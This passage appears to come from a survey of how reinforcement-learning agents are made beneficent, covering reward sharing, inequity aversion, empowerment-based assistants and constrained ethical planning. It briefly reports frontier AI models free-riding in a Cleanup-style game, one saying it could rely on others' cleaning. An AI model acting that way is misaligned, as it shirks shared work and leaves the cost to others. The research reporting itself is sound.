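At $p = 0.25$ the agent is indifferent between keeping the apple and giving it away, and at $p = 0.5$ giving is dominant. Unlike a donation bonus, this incentive depends on how much the receiver benefits. If the apple were worth nothing to the receiver, no $p$ below 1 would make the agent give it away. The agent would therefore have no reason to keep filling a donation box that nobody takes from, which was the main waste in the Ethical Gathering Game.

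An agent that cares too much about others' rewards can lower the total reward. With $p = 0.8$, it would give up an apple worth 1 to itself even if the receiver gained only half as much. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore prefer to keep $p$ at or below 0.5, where an agent sacrifices its own reward only if the total goes up.

They focused mostly on games where helping is worthwhile only if both agents do it, like lifting the heavy gate. Suppose lifting together is worth 2 to each agent, staying away is always worth 1, and lifting alone is worth -2. A selfish agent will lift only if it expects at least a 75% chance that its partner will lift. With $p = 0.5$, this threshold falls to 37.5%, because the agent also counts the harm to a partner left lifting alone. They proved that in such simple two-player games, making just one agent prosocial enough leads both to cooperate. This often didn't work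 in larger groups. In a five-player game where the result depended on whoever made the least effort, the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

### An orchard and a river

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents in Harvest and Cleanup. Each apple gives a reward of 1 in both games.

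Harvest is a version of the commons game described earlier, where agents can strip an orchard bare. At each step, an empty spot has a 0.5% chance of growing an apple if one apple is within two squares, 2% if two are, and 5% if three or more are. An agent that picks the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1, but no more apples grow there for anyone until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and waste builds up in the river that waters it. The apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a certain level they don't grow at all. Each game starts just past that level, so an agent has to clean the river before any apples will grow. Cleaning earns no reward and takes the agent away from the apples.

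An agent can also fire a beam in either game to fine another agent. This costs the user 1 and the target 50.

Harvest requires restraint, which is close to non-maleficence, since a group that did nothing would leave the orchard in perfect condition. In Cleanup, no apples grow unless at least one agent cleans, which benefits the rest of the group. Cleanup is therefore the better test of beneficence, although cleaners can also eat the apples they help to grow.

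Researchers still use both games. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, includes three versions of the commons harvest. *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses a version of Harvest in which the beam temporarily removes players instead of fining them, as in the original commons game.

### Envy and guilt

The agents in Hughes and colleagues' experiments don't simply add up rewards. They dislike inequality, as many people do in a well-known economic model by Fehr and Schmidt. For $N$ agents with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, agent $i$ has a utility of

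$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0).$$

The first penalty applies when others have more than the agent, and the second when they have less. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt expected $\alpha$ to be larger than $\beta$ for most people, and the agents did best with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

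In a game with many steps, two equally successful agents rarely eat at the same moment. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how fast the past fades. The agent's reward at each step is what it just earned minus the two penalties, computed from these totals. Every agent can see everyone's totals.

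| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Poor result for the group | Poor result for the group |
| Guilty | Two of the five clean regularly, and the group earns a lot | Small improvement |
| Envious | No improvement | Large improvement, even with only one envious agent in five |

Guilt works in Cleanup because a guilty agent can reduce its penalty most quickly by cleaning, which grows apples for the agents who have fewer. In Harvest, envy works because envious agents fine whoever is picking fastest. The others learn to slow down, so the orchard lasts longer, but the fines also take a very large amount of reward from the group.

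The timing of the penalties mattered. An agent that strips a patch gets its apples at once and suffers the loss much later, so a learner has trouble connecting the two. Guilt and fines, however, arrive while the agent is still taking too much. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity penalties, the benefit disappeared.

### Helping the rich and fining the rich

To see whether either kind of agent is beneficent, suppose agent A has 4 apples and agent B has 10. A can do nothing, spend 1 apple to give B 3 more, or spend 1 apple to destroy 5 of B's. The last three columns show what each outcome is worth to A if A is selfish, shares rewards with $p = 0.5$, or is averse to inequality with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

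| A's choice | A and B afterwards | Total | Selfish | Sharing | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4, 10 | 14 | **4** | 7 | −26 |
| Help B | 3, 13 | 16 | 3 | **8** | −47 |
| Fine B | 3, 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | **−7** |

The inequity-averse agent fines B. Nobody gains and the group loses 6 apples, yet A's utility goes up by 19. Philosophers call this levelling down. The sharing agent does help someone, but that someone is the richer of the two. (A maximin rule would leave things alone, since both actions lower the smaller holding.)

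Guilt comes closer to beneficence than envy does. If A had the 10 apples and B the 4, giving B one apple would leave A with one fewer and narrow the gap by 2, so A would prefer to give it whenever $\beta$ is above 0.5. However, if $\beta$ is above 1, A would also rather leave an apple on the tree than eat it and get further ahead. In the real games, the penalty recurs at every step until the totals fade, so smaller values of $\beta$ have a similar effect.

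Hughes and colleagues found both helping and levelling down in three small games where two agents are in separate rooms. In one, the poorer agent can press a button that removes all the richer agent's uncollected apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained nothing by doing so, while selfish agents never did. In another, the richer agent can add apples to the poorer agent's room without losing anything. In the third, one agent has all the apples and can send the ones it hasn't eaten to the other. Guilty agents gave apples in both of these games, even in the third, where this could only reduce their own harvest.

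Guilt can produce real generosity in an agent, but only towards agents who currently have less. Envy in Harvest leads agents to punish those who take more than they do, which saves the orchard as a side effect. It seems wrong to call that beneficence, even though the group is better off than a group of selfish agents.

### Who does the cleaning

An agent that shares rewards has the opposite weakness, because others can take advantage of it. Suppose an agent with $p = 0.5$ plays the apple-giving game ten times with a selfish partner. It gives every time and gets nothing back, so it ends with −10 and its partner with 30. By its own measure it scores 10, instead of the 0 it would have got by keeping its apples, so it has no reason to stop. The formula has no equivalent of Murphy's fair share, or of a point where the giver has too little left, because an apple always counts as 1 no matter who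 holds it.

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that other agents may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues report a similar problem with guilty agents. In Cleanup, guilty agents sustained cooperation only when they made up most of the group, because selfish members took advantage of their work.

The problem can persist even when every agent shares its reward. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) gave both agents the average of their two rewards in a two-player version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time. In all ten runs, one agent cleaned while the other ate.

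| Agents | Apples per step, both agents | Runs in which both clean |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Sharing everything equally | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |

Selfish pairs also split into a cleaner and an eater every time, so sharing didn't cause the split. Sharing made the harvest about 50% larger but its division more unequal. Wei and colleagues' equality scores imply that the better-off agent got roughly 97% of the reward in a sharing pair and 83% in a selfish one. Both agents in a sharing pair want the same total and neither cares who eats, so this isn't exploitation in the usual sense, but it still harms the cleaner if hunger is bad for it.

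The last row of the table is Wei and colleagues' own design. In the notation used above, it is

$$u_i = \left((1-p)\,R_i^{\rho} + p\,R_j^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the agents' returns and $\rho$ controls how much inequality matters. With $\rho = 1$ this is the plain weighted sum, and lower values make unequal outcomes worth less. For example, take $p = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$. Returns of 10 and 10 are worth 10, but returns of 16 and 4, with the same total, are worth only 9. Reducing the 16 to 4 would lower the value again, to 4.

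This improves on inequity aversion because, as long as returns are positive, $u_i$ rises whenever either agent gains, so an agent can never do better by levelling down. Wei and colleagues used $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.2$ in Cleanup. When agents were so altruistic that they gave almost no weight to their own return, the rewards and the cleaning became very unequal again. The Cleanup experiments had only two agents, and Wei and colleagues chose the two parameters by searching for values that worked, so it isn't clear how well the design would work in a larger group.

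### Training generosity instead

All the agents above learn from a reward for what happens to themselves and others. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, tried to build agents with virtues instead. Vishwanath and colleagues list only four papers on reinforcement learning that follow virtue ethics, which is harder to code than rules or outcomes.

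In Stenseke's world, BridgeWorld, 100 agents live on a central island, and only one of the four outer islands has food at any time. Each day an agent crosses a bridge to look for food and has a 10% chance of falling into the water. Another agent on the same bridge can try to rescue it, but both drown if the rescue fails. Hungry agents can beg for food, and agents can ask one another where the food is.

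Every agent has three virtues, courage, generosity and honesty, each stored as a number between −1 and 1. If an agent's generosity is above 0, it gives food to anyone who begs. If its courage is higher than the current strength of the stream, it tries to save a drowning agent. After each such choice, the agent adjusts the relevant virtue according to whether the act served its idea of a good life. For one type of agent, a good life means keeping its own food and staying out of the water. For another, it means earning praise and avoiding blame from other agents.

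| Agents | Death rate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.45 | 0.51 |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 0.26 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 0.04 |
| Mix of selfish and selfless goals | 1.84 | 0.03 |

The mixed type did best. Agents that learned from praise and blame did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing, and results for the non-learning agents varied so much that the gap could easily be chance. Stenseke explains that praise encourages agents to attempt reckless rescues and give away food they need. The non-learning agents were still subject to a kind of natural selection, because most agents that died were replaced by a cross between two living ones. The most self-sacrificing agents tended to die first, and in one run average generosity fell to −0.28.

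Stenseke considers the objection that this is consequentialism in disguise, since outcomes train the virtues. He replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while the agent's character produces the act. But the Q-learning agents in the apple games also learn from outcomes and then choose actions using the values they have learned. The more important difference is that each of Stenseke's agents has a single number for generosity, which applies to every beggar. This number makes the agent's character easy to inspect, and it is the nearest thing in these experiments to benevolence (the trait) as opposed to beneficence (the act). It also makes the agent crude, since a generous agent in BridgeWorld gives food away even when it is about to starve, whereas an agent in the Ethical Gathering Game can learn to donate only when it has more than ten apples. Stenseke expects larger networks to allow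 more nuanced virtues.

### Social preferences in 2026

Recent work still mostly treats beneficence as a reward rather than a constraint. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) compares several social preferences in five-agent Cleanup and a seven-agent version of Harvest.

In Cleanup, purely benevolent agents were the most productive, collecting 1,530 apples per game between them. Each agent's reward was its own plus a weighted average of everyone else's. But the poorest agent earned nothing throughout training, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. So the split between cleaners and eaters that Wei and colleagues saw in pairs also appears in larger groups. Mohamed and colleagues also report *Nash welfare*, a geometric mean that falls towards zero if any agent has nothing. It was only 70 for this group, although the average agent earned about 300.

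The original form of inequity aversion has done poorly in later work. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents in Cleanup stopped eating, consistent with the arithmetic for $\beta$ above. Mohamed and colleagues think the penalty misrepresents the cleaners' position, because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even if the cleaner is about to get plenty of apples. In Harvest, inequity-averse agents nearly stopped picking apples or fined one another, and the group's total reward averaged −1,935. A successful fine reduces the two agents' combined reward by 51, so this total is equivalent to about 38 fines per game with no apples to offset them.

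The paper mainly aims to remove the unrealistic assumption that agents can read one another's rewards directly. All the agents above can do this, but people and real machines generally can't. Mohamed and colleagues' agents see only what the others observe and do. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies that prediction to the others to estimate what it would have earned in their place. A further term estimates what it could expect to earn from that point on.

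With this foresight, inequity aversion worked well in Cleanup. Each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The group collected roughly 12% fewer apples than the benevolent group, but its Nash welfare was higher, at 270.

However, when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window around themselves, the same foresight made cooperation among inequity-averse agents collapse, because they reacted to reward gaps that didn't exist. Benevolent agents that used their estimates in a different part of the learning process kept cooperating. In Harvest, benevolent agents that could observe others' rewards still collected the most apples, but nearly all the extra apples went to one agent.

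Newer and more capable systems still need a preference of this kind. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier AI models in a game based on Cleanup, where each agent saw and pursued only its own reward. None of the models fully solved the dilemma. One agent explained that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

Mohamed and colleagues also tried a group in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. An agent that imagines itself in another's place can't detect this difference, because it assumes the other agent gets the reward it would have got itself. In every version, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest, even when agents read the others' true rewards.

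## Helping without knowing what the other wants: rewarding wider choice

In the gathering games, everyone wants apples, so the designers can reward an agent for giving them away. Outside a simulation, a helper often doesn't know what the other person wants, and that person may not be able to explain it. Some researchers therefore reward the helper for widening the other person's choices. Someone who can reach more places, or has more influence over what happens next, has a better chance of getting what they want, whatever it is.

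### Counting the cells someone can reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, start from *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and staying alive. AI safety researchers usually treat this as a danger, but Franzmeyer and colleagues base a way of helping on it. If most agents benefit from keeping their options open, a helper can do some good by keeping another agent's options open. This reasoning is about most goals, so it can fail for a particular person's goal.

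Their experiments have a leader, which pursues its own goal, and a helper, which earns reward according to how much choice the leader has. They measure choice in three ways. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader could be in after $n$ steps. *Entropic choice* also takes into account how likely each state is:

$$-\sum_s P(s)\log P(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that the leader is in state $s$ after $n$ steps. *Immediate choice* looks only one step ahead and measures how evenly the leader spreads its probability over its possible actions. (The longer-range measures hold the helper's own actions fixed, because otherwise it could earn reward by moving itself around.)

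For example, suppose the leader stands in the middle of a 3-by-3 room. A closed door, one cell wide, separates this room from another 3-by-3 room. The leader can move in four directions or stay put, and the table shows how many cells it could occupy.

| Steps ahead | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 9 | 19 |

A helper that looks six steps ahead gains 10 by opening the door, while one that looks a single step ahead gains nothing.

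Franzmeyer and colleagues found the same dependence on the horizon in a similar gridworld. The leader's apple was behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. With a long horizon and enough weight on the future, the helper went to the switch and stayed there. With a short horizon and little weight on the future, it didn't, and the leader never got the apple.

In another gridworld, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage. The leader needed no help, but a helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance. A leader at the end of a passage one cell wide can reach only four cells in three steps, compared with nine from the middle of a small room, so the helper protected the leader's options by keeping it away from its only goal. Helpers with longer horizons did not block the entrance.

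### Against helpers that know the reward

In larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues compared helpers rewarded for widening the leader's choice with helpers trained on the leader's own reward. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the helper rewarded for immediate choice did about as well as the one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for choice protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the choice measure gives feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes only when the leader is caught or leaves the area.

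In a third test, which had no map, a helper received one unit each of three resources and divided them between two consumers, each of which wanted only two of the three. Consumers failed to get what they were trying to consume 33.6% of the time when the helper assigned resources at random, and 8.1% of the time when it knew their rewards. With the four versions of the choice measure, the failure rates were between 7.1% and 8.2%, too close to 8.1% to distinguish from it.

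These are good results for a helper that never sees the leader's reward, but the helper still gets some indirect information about what the leader wants. In the foraging and tag games, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's trained policy, which reflects those wants. They suggest that a helper could learn to estimate the policy by watching the leader.

Immediate choice can also be lower for a leader with a clear goal than for one with none. A leader that takes one of its five actions with probability 96% and the others with 1% each scores 14% of the maximum, while a leader that has no goal and picks actions uniformly at random scores 100%. In the foraging game, the measure worked because a leader without a partner mostly waited beside an apple, and help freed it to move on. The helper couldn't remove apples by itself. If it could, it might have raised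 the leader's score by removing them all and leaving the leader without a goal.

### Influence over what happens next

*Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions affect future states. Suppose a lift has two buttons and serves two floors. If each button leads to a different floor, the passenger has one bit of empowerment. If the buttons are broken and the lift goes to a random floor, the passenger could still end up on either, but has no empowerment at all. Formally, for action sequences $A$ and resulting states $S'$,

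$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} \left[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \right],$$

where $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty. The bracket is the uncertainty about the future that disappears once the person's actions are known. In a world without chance, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so opening the door in the example above raises it from 3.17 to 4.25 bits over six steps.

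In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used this to train assistants. They illustrated it with a robot that controls four doors. One door is too small for the person, and another leads to a place the person can already reach through a third, so opening all four gives the person no more choice than opening the right two.

In one experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a corner or the centre of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with *goal inference*, in which the assistant guesses the person's goal from their movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, and the average number of steps in successful trials.

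| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Guesses among all cells | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |

Guessing the person's goal works better when the assistant has a short, correct list of possible goals. When guessing fails, the assistant puts a block on the true goal and gets stuck, because the person waits beside the block and this gives the assistant no new evidence. The empowerment assistant never got stuck this way, but the person took longer to reach the goal.

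Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft, with a learning copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included a bonus based on a rough estimate of empowerment, and 17% of the time when it didn't. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions. Some said that the lander was steadier but that they had less control over its side thrusters. The copilot may therefore have helped mainly by making the lander easier to fly. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot kept the lander hovering and prevented the player from landing.

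The method's success also depends on its horizon. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' two gridworlds, the helping agent opened the door only with horizons of two to five steps, and stayed out of the leader's way only with horizons of one or two.

### An assistant that stops at the decision

The original definition of empowerment uses the best possible way of acting, which is hard to compute and may have little to do with what a person does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces it with *effective empowerment*, the influence of the person's actions under their actual behaviour. The paper also proves that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward if possible goals are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable, the person is roughly rational and the horizon is long enough. The even spread is a strong assumption,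 since most people have no use for most of the states they could bring about.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language-model assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block containing one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

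They took existing programs and used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a cutoff. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.5. The running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.45, so with a cutoff of 0.8 the assistant writes the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

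The information an action gives about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about the action beforehand, so predictable typing has little effective empowerment and the assistant may as well do it. But unpredictable typing can also have little effective empowerment. A variable's name can be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, so an assistant using this method will sometimes stop for decisions that don't matter.

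In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would prefer the trained assistant to an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

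The programmers clearly liked an assistant that interrupted less, but its suggestions were also about half as long, so it is harder to tell whether they liked where it chose to stop. The cutoff was only about 6% in this study, compared with about 80% in the tests with simulated programmers. Those tests did compare several fixed lengths, and with one assistant model the method more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, where the goal is unusually clear.

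### Empowering one person at another's expense

One person may want a door open while another wants it shut. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, an assistant and a bystander in small gridworlds. They trained the assistant to help the user and then measured the bystander's effective empowerment. They counted the bystander as disempowered if this was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The percentages below are shares of 100 random layouts.

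| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any fall in empowerment, however small, so an assistant with no average effect on bystanders could produce a rate near 50% by chance. This makes the middle of the range hard to interpret, but not the 96%. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because its movements interfered with helping the user. The other assistant already assumed the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

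In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it wouldn't help the user. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission. It counts as a loss only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes move the right box by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the assistant has harmed someone or merely failed to help, which is the difference between violating non-maleficence and falling short of beneficence.

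An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly overall. They gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that the method doesn't determine who should have priority, a problem that also arises when adding up rewards such as apples.

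### Freedoms worth having

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a definition of benefit that makes some options count for more than others. They build on the *capability approach* of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges a person's situation by what they are able to do and be. Resources are only one input. A library helps someone read only if they know the language, can get to the building and live in a society that lets them in. In London and Heidari's notation, a person with resources $x$, characteristics $c$ and social conditions $s$, who uses those resources in the way $f$, achieves

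$$b = f(x; s, c),$$

a list of *functionings*, such as being healthy, reading or working. They then distinguish three sets.

- $Q$ contains every combination of functionings the person could achieve.
- $Q^*$, the person's *real freedom*, contains the combinations that also meet a minimum on every basic capability, such as life, bodily health and control over one's environment.
- $M$ contains the combinations that no available alternative beats according to the person's own considered values.

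An interaction is beneficent if it improves at least one of these. A set improves if the new set has a counterpart at least as good for everything in the old one, and a better counterpart for at least one thing. If only $Q$ improves, the benefit is weak. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for their phone to play music. A *meaningful* benefit has to improve $Q^*$ or $M$.

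Counting options comes closest to measuring the size of $Q$. London and Heidari give a better account of beneficence, because they explain why an option matters. But their account is much worse as a reward, because a learning agent needs a single number and they deliberately leave some ways of life unranked against others. They also state that they don't currently intend anyone to implement the model in code.

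### Storerooms, scams and a starving leader

The difference shows up most clearly with options nobody wants. In the two-room example, opening the door adds ten cells whether the second room is a kitchen or an empty storeroom. Effective empowerment handles this better, because a room that the person never enters adds nothing. However, people also stop trying doors that have always been locked. Someone who has given up on leaving would gain no effective empowerment when the door first opened, even if leaving was what they had always wanted. (Franzmeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by training the leader beside a randomly moving helper, so the door sometimes opened.)

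Options can also harm their holder. If a fence keeps the leader out of a pit, a helper that counts cells may gain by removing it. A long horizon will discourage the helper from doing this, because a leader stuck in a pit has few options afterwards, but many bad options leave a person's freedom of movement intact. London and Heidari discuss software that an older person installs to block scam calls, or that stops someone from sending messages while drunk. Both reduce the number of options and help the person live by their own values. Under their formal definition, however, removing an option that the person already considers worse leaves $M$ unchanged, so the software counts as a meaningful benefit only if protection from one's own lapses is itself a new and better way to live.

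A third difficulty arises when a person needs food rather than choice. Suppose the leader in the 3-by-3 room will starve after five steps, and a meal would keep it alive for another ten. The helper can either provide the meal or open the door to the next room, which has no food. The table shows the number of states the leader could be in, with death counted as a single state.

| Steps ahead | Open the door | Provide the meal |
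|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 9 |
| 12 | 1 | 9 |

The helper opens the door and lets the leader starve with the shorter horizon, but provides the meal with the longer one. This supports Franzmeyer and colleagues' view that staying alive is part of having choices. But the helper still has to know when hunger becomes fatal, and it provides the meal only because a dead leader has no choices. It would have little reason to relieve pain that didn't limit the leader's movement. The capability account justifies the meal more directly, since food lifts the leader above a basic minimum of health. When a need is this well known, the donation bonus from the gathering games seems a better guide than choice.

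### Who is being paternalistic?

The strongest argument for rewarding choice is that it leaves the decision with the person. A helper that aims at someone's welfare has to act on its own idea of what is good for them. Du and colleagues compare two robots that help a person get to the end of a blocked hallway. One carries the person there, while the other clears a path, which leaves them free to turn back.

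This is a serious objection to welfare-based rewards, though London and Heidari allow some paternalism. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and a friend pulls him off. Such interference is justified when the helper knows what the person would choose if well informed, the person is missing a relevant fact, there is no way to tell them in time, and the interference does less harm than the mistake would. A monitoring device that a son installs for his mother's safety fails this test if she knows the risks and would rather have privacy.

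A choice-maximising helper can fail the same test. The helper that blocked the passage to the apple didn't know what the leader wanted, and the leader wasn't missing any relevant fact. The copilot that kept the lander in the air had the same fault. Both tried to keep options open for someone who was trying to use one up. People often give up options on purpose, for instance when they marry or sign a lease.

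The capability account avoids this mistake because it requires the helper to defer to the person's own values above the basic minimum, and to let people choose to live below parts of that minimum, for example by working longer hours than they need to. But the helper can do this only if it knows those values, and choice measures were meant to avoid inferring them. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. In their gridworld, whenever goal inference left a block on the true goal, switching to empowerment would have moved the block away.

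## Beneficence as a constraint: planning under moral duties

Most of the agents discussed so far help because helping is rewarded, so a large enough reward for something else could outweigh it. A designer can instead rule out every policy that violates a moral principle and let the agent pursue its task with the policies that remain. This works well for prohibitions, such as not pushing people off a bridge, but it is harder for beneficence because a duty to help often lets the agent choose when to help.

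### Three apples or all of them

Suppose an agent needs ten apples to survive and may give away any others. Each apple it keeps adds 1 to its individual return, and each one it gives away adds 1 to its ethical return. The table shows how many apples it gives away under three ethical weights and under a constraint to give away at least three.

| Apples at the start | Weight 0.9 | Weight 1.1 | Weight 10 | Give at least three |
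|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No policy qualifies |

No weight reliably makes the agent with 16 apples donate exactly three. The agent keeps everything if the weight is below 1, gives away every spare apple if it is above 1, and has no preference if it is exactly 1. If each extra apple were worth less to the agent than the last, some weight would produce three donations, but the designer would have to know how much less. With a constraint, the designer can set the minimum number of donations directly.

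With 12 apples, a weight above 1 still produces two donations, but the constraint has no solution because the agent can't give away three apples and keep ten. The designer has to specify what the agent should do instead, such as coming as close to the minimum as it can.

A constraint on the average ethical return also lets an agent offset harm with good deeds. In the garbage example from the first section, a minimum ethical return of 0 led the agent to push the garbage aside, for an individual return of 7. If the agent can choose at random, it does better by flipping a coin between throwing the garbage (individual return 10, ethical return −1) and using the bin (5 and 1). Its average individual return is then 7.5, and its average ethical return of 0 satisfies the constraint, even though it endangers someone half the time. To prevent this, the designer needs a separate limit on penalties.

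### A test for whole policies

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, gave the constrained approach a general form. They wanted to keep the task and the ethics separate, because small changes to a combined reward can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour. In their formulation, a moral principle $\rho$ is a test that each policy either passes or fails, and the agent solves

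$$\max_\pi V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \rho(\pi) = \text{true}.$$

Obeying the principle may make the agent worse at its task. Svegliato and colleagues call this loss the *price of morality* and define it as the largest difference in value, over all states, between the best policy overall and the best policy that obeys the principle. If no policy obeys it, they advise the developer to reconsider the system's moral implications and perhaps change the model or the requirements.

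A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and so is the expected penalty for neglecting duties. The planning problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

They encoded simplified versions of three ethical theories.

- *Divine command theory* judges an action by whether a divine entity commands or forbids it. Here, a policy passes if it has no chance of entering any state on a forbidden list.
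- *Prima facie duties*, a theory from the philosopher W. D. Ross, allows duties to conflict. Each neglected duty carries a penalty, and a policy passes if its expected total penalty is within a tolerance.
- *Virtue ethics* asks what a virtuous person would do. A policy passes if, in every state, it takes an action that a moral exemplar took in that state.

The test case was a simulated car crossing a city. Pedestrian traffic was light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2, and the car could drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour below or above it. The table shows the price of morality on three trips, as a percentage of what the car achieves without ethical constraints.

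| Theory | Requirement | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | Never exceed the limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | Also stay below the limit in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
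| Virtue ethics | Copy a cautious driver | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue ethics | Also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

A higher tolerance reduces the added cost of acting ethically. The car uses up some of its tolerance by randomly choosing whether to drive faster on the first road, much like the coin flip in the garbage example. Avoiding highways and crowded places nearly doubled the cost of the second trip. These figures measure only the added cost to the driver, so a designer can't use them to judge whether the benefit to pedestrians was worth it.

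The second and sixth rows are identical. The cautious driver keeps to the speed limit in light traffic and stays below it in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest way to obey the stricter list of prohibitions. So the choice of theory matters less than the examples or forbidden states people supply. The last row doesn't fit the published definition, which accepts an action if it matches *any* of the examples. Adding examples should allow more policies, so it can't make the fastest one slower. Presumably the car had to match both kinds of example.

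Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to program some driving rules in two ways. The car could commit a minor violation at most once per trip on average, but could never speed in heavy traffic. With the ethical framework, every expert produced the best possible policy, in 24 minutes on average. When they changed the reward instead, they took 45 minutes, and most of their policies either broke the rules or drove more slowly than necessary. The sample was small, and the task suited the framework, which accepts a tolerance such as "at most once on average" as an input. Adjusting a reward can easily take the car from too many violations to too few, as adjusting the weight did with the apples.

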